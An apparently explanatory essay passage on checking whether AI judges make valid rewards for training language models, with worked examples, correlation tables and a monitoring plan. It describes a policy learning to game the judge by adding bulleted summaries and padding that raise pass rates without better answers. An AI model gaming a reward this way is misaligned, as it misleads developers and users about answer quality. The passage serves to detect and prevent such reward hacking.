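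None of this detects a bias that all the judges share. If every judge scores bulleted responses higher, the analysis counts the resulting differences in score as variance between responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes the same problem with judges that favour whichever answer they see first. Swapping the order exposes that bias, because each judge's two verdicts then contradict each other. To expose a bias towards bullets, the study likewise has to vary them, by having judges score each response with and without bullets. The analysis can then estimate the variance due to bullets separately.

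### From the expected score to the quality

A developer also has to compare the judge with another measure of organisation. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) describes how to do this for several qualities at once. The researcher measures each quality by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

Suppose an AI judge scores bicycle repair instructions on organisation and accuracy. Readers then use the same instructions. The time they take to find a given step measures organisation, and the number of steps that work measures accuracy. The correlations in the table are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

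| | Judge: organisation | Judge: accuracy | Readers: speed | Readers: steps that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: organisation | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: accuracy | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Readers: speed | 0.40 | 0.35 | (0.80) | |
| Readers: steps that work | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

The judge's organisation score correlates at 0.40 with readers' speed, which is some evidence that it measures organisation. But it also correlates at 0.80 with the judge's accuracy score, which correlates with readers' speed almost as strongly as the organisation score does (0.35). The two scores therefore barely distinguish organisation from accuracy.

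The reader tests suggest that the two qualities are not closely related, since speed and working steps correlate at only 0.20. Correcting for random error raises this correlation to 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and raises the correlation between the judge's two scores from 0.80 to 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. The judge's scores are therefore much more strongly correlated than the qualities seem to be, which suggests a halo effect.

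Feuer and colleagues had scores only from AI judges, so they couldn't use this comparison to check whether a halo effect caused their high correlations. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Adding a second AI judge to the matrix would be a weak test, because two judges with the same preferences would agree even if neither measured the intended quality.

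Researchers have since developed statistical models that try to separate the effects of quality and method. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge on a solution, and researchers disagree about which version to use. For a rubric with a few criteria, comparing the correlations directly may be enough.

The reader tests are also one way to measure an outcome without the rubric. Teenagers could read one of two randomly assigned versions of the explanation of why the sea is salty, then put the three stages in order. If the judge prefers the version with a bulleted summary but its readers do no better, the summary has earned reward without helping them. As with anchor examples, the most useful answers to test are plain ones with a clear order and ornate ones without it.

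Scoring software can also agree closely with human scores by relying on irrelevant features. Ferrara and Qunbar (2022), in *Validity Arguments for AI‐Based Automated Scores*, argue that such software should be transparent and rely on relevant features as far as is currently feasible. They concede that many programs need some hard-to-explain features to be very accurate.

Outcomes are also imperfect measures of an answer's quality. Some teenagers already know why the sea is salty, and a dull explanation may teach the order of the steps as well as an engaging one. Waiting to see what happens to patients who follow medical advice would be slow and often unethical. In such cases, the developer has to rely on experts who compare answers without seeing the rubric.

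### From the quality to the decision to train

A score that measures the intended quality in the starting model's answers may still be a poor reward. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that supporting a score's meaning and supporting a particular use of it are different tasks, and objects to calling both "validity". A developer who only wants to compare two finished models can check the score on their existing answers, but training produces new answers that didn't exist when the developer ran the checks.

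In a made-up example, half of a policy's answers are well organised, both before and after training. The judge passes 90% of the well-organised answers. It passes 60% of the badly organised answers that open with a bulleted summary and 5% of those that don't. One in ten of the badly organised answers opens with a summary before training, and all of them do afterwards.

| | Before training | After training |
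|---|---|---|
| Badly organised answers that pass | 10.5% | 60% |
| All answers that pass | 50% | 75% |
| Passing answers that are well organised | 90% | 60% |

The pass rate rises by half although no answer is better organised. The judge grades each kind of answer as it did before, but the policy now writes more of the kind that the judge grades wrongly. In a check before training, 90% of passing answers would have deserved to pass, so the developer might reasonably have approved the rubric.

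The developer can look for this problem before the full run by sampling 64 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. If people find these answers more ornate than randomly chosen ones but no better organised, training will probably have the same effect. This check covers only answers the starting model already writes, but a short trial run is a harder test because the policy can learn new behaviours.

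*LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting AI judges, asks users to consider the consequences of a misleading evaluation and, following Messick, suggests comparing them with the likely effects of plausible alternatives. One alternative to a doubtful criterion is to leave it out. The developer could run two short trials that are identical except that only one includes the criterion "well organised", then have experts compare the resulting answers. An imperfect criterion may still improve the answers, but if it doesn't, the developer has little reason to use it.

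### Monitoring the run

The training judge's score is little help in deciding when to stop training. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or near the end. Yet the medical policy trained with the weak judge scored highest on HealthBench at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The interval, the number of prompts and the three judges in the first row of the plan below come from their study. The other numbers are suggestions that a developer would have to adapt.

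| Check | Interval | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out judges | 25 steps | Three strong judges from different model families apply the rubric to answers to 300 fixed prompts | The training judge's score rises while theirs stalls or falls |
| Surface features | 25 steps | A program counts words, headings, bullets and stock phrases in the same answers | A feature passes a limit set before training |
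| Expert readings | 100 steps | Experts compare new answers with those of the last approved version, without seeing the rubric or knowing which is which | They prefer the older answers |
| Matched pairs | 100 steps | The training judge scores new answers with and without the feature that has grown most | The feature raises the pass rate |

The developer should fix the stopping rule in advance. One possible rule is to stop and return to the last approved version if either of two things happens:

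- Experts prefer the older answers, and a second sample of answers confirms it.
- The held-out judges' score hasn't improved for 100 steps while the training judge's score has kept rising.

A surge in headings or length would trigger an early expert reading but wouldn't stop the run, because the new headings may help readers. The rule requires a second sample to protect against false alarms. If nothing had changed, each expert reading, tested at the 5% level, would wrongly favour the older version 2.5% of the time. Over ten readings, the chance of at least one such result is about 22%, but requiring the second sample to agree cuts it to less than 1%.

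The expert readings are necessary because the held-out judges apply the same rubric as the training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science run with the strong judge, the training judge and the held-out panel largely agreed, but when the panel's models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's only 37.6% of the time.

These checks can become less reliable over time. A developer who adjusts the rubric after every warning gradually fits it to the held-out judges and prompts, so one set of prompts and readers should stay unused until the end. Judges accessed over the internet may also change. Sunkavalli had each judge rescore 12 fixed essays at intervals, and one judge became unavailable partway through the study. Using a fixed version of the judge and rescoring a few old answers at each check would reveal most such changes.

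### What the checks cost

If one call covers all the criteria for an answer, each check by the held-out judges takes 900 calls, which adds up to 16,200 calls to expensive models over 450 steps. Comparing the policy's probabilities with and without the rubric is cheaper, because it needs ten answers to each of 300 prompts and no other judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. It can replace only the held-out judges, though, because it doesn't test whether the rubric rewards the right things. If the rubric rewards bullets, a policy that learns to add them will appear to improve.

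Expert time is usually a tighter limit. Detecting that experts prefer one version 70% of the time takes about 47 comparisons, or roughly three hours at four minutes each. Detecting a 60% preference takes 194 comparisons and about 13 hours. A developer who has time for only the smaller sample will detect a sharp decline but may miss a slow one. Comparing new answers with those from much earlier in the run makes a slow decline easier to detect.

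Running a matched-pair test on every criterion in a large collection of rubrics is impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics average about 26 criteria per prompt, or some 325,000 across the collection, so testing each criterion with 194 pairs would require about 63 million pairs. A developer can instead group similar criteria, such as all those about clarity, and draw the pairs for each group from many prompts. Because a group's average can hide a few very bad criteria, the developer should also read the individual criteria on which padding changed the most verdicts.

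### Whose judgement is the standard?

Experts are a questionable standard when they disagree with one another, as Diederich's readers and the physics markers did. Experts can also be swayed by surface features. Mahmoud and colleagues say their panel of AI judges is "not ground truth", and the same is true of a panel of people.

The objection is strongest against broad questions such as "Which answer is better?", because people tend to agree more on narrow ones. In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. A matched-pair test of "well organised" is narrower still, because people only have to confirm that the padding didn't change the order of the ideas. Reader tests don't require anyone's opinion of the answer.

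For broad questions, the developer can use two groups of experts with different backgrounds, such as teachers and technical writers, and report their preferences separately. If both groups prefer the older answers, the developer has a good reason to stop training. If the groups differ, more readings won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whose needs the model should serve.

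Experts who all like bulleted summaries would approve a policy that adds one to every answer. A reader test could show that the summaries don't help people find a step, but the developer first has to decide that finding a step quickly is what matters. Another developer might care more about whether people enjoy reading the answer or remember it a week later. Kane's method requires the developer to state that choice as part of the argument, so critics can dispute it before training starts.
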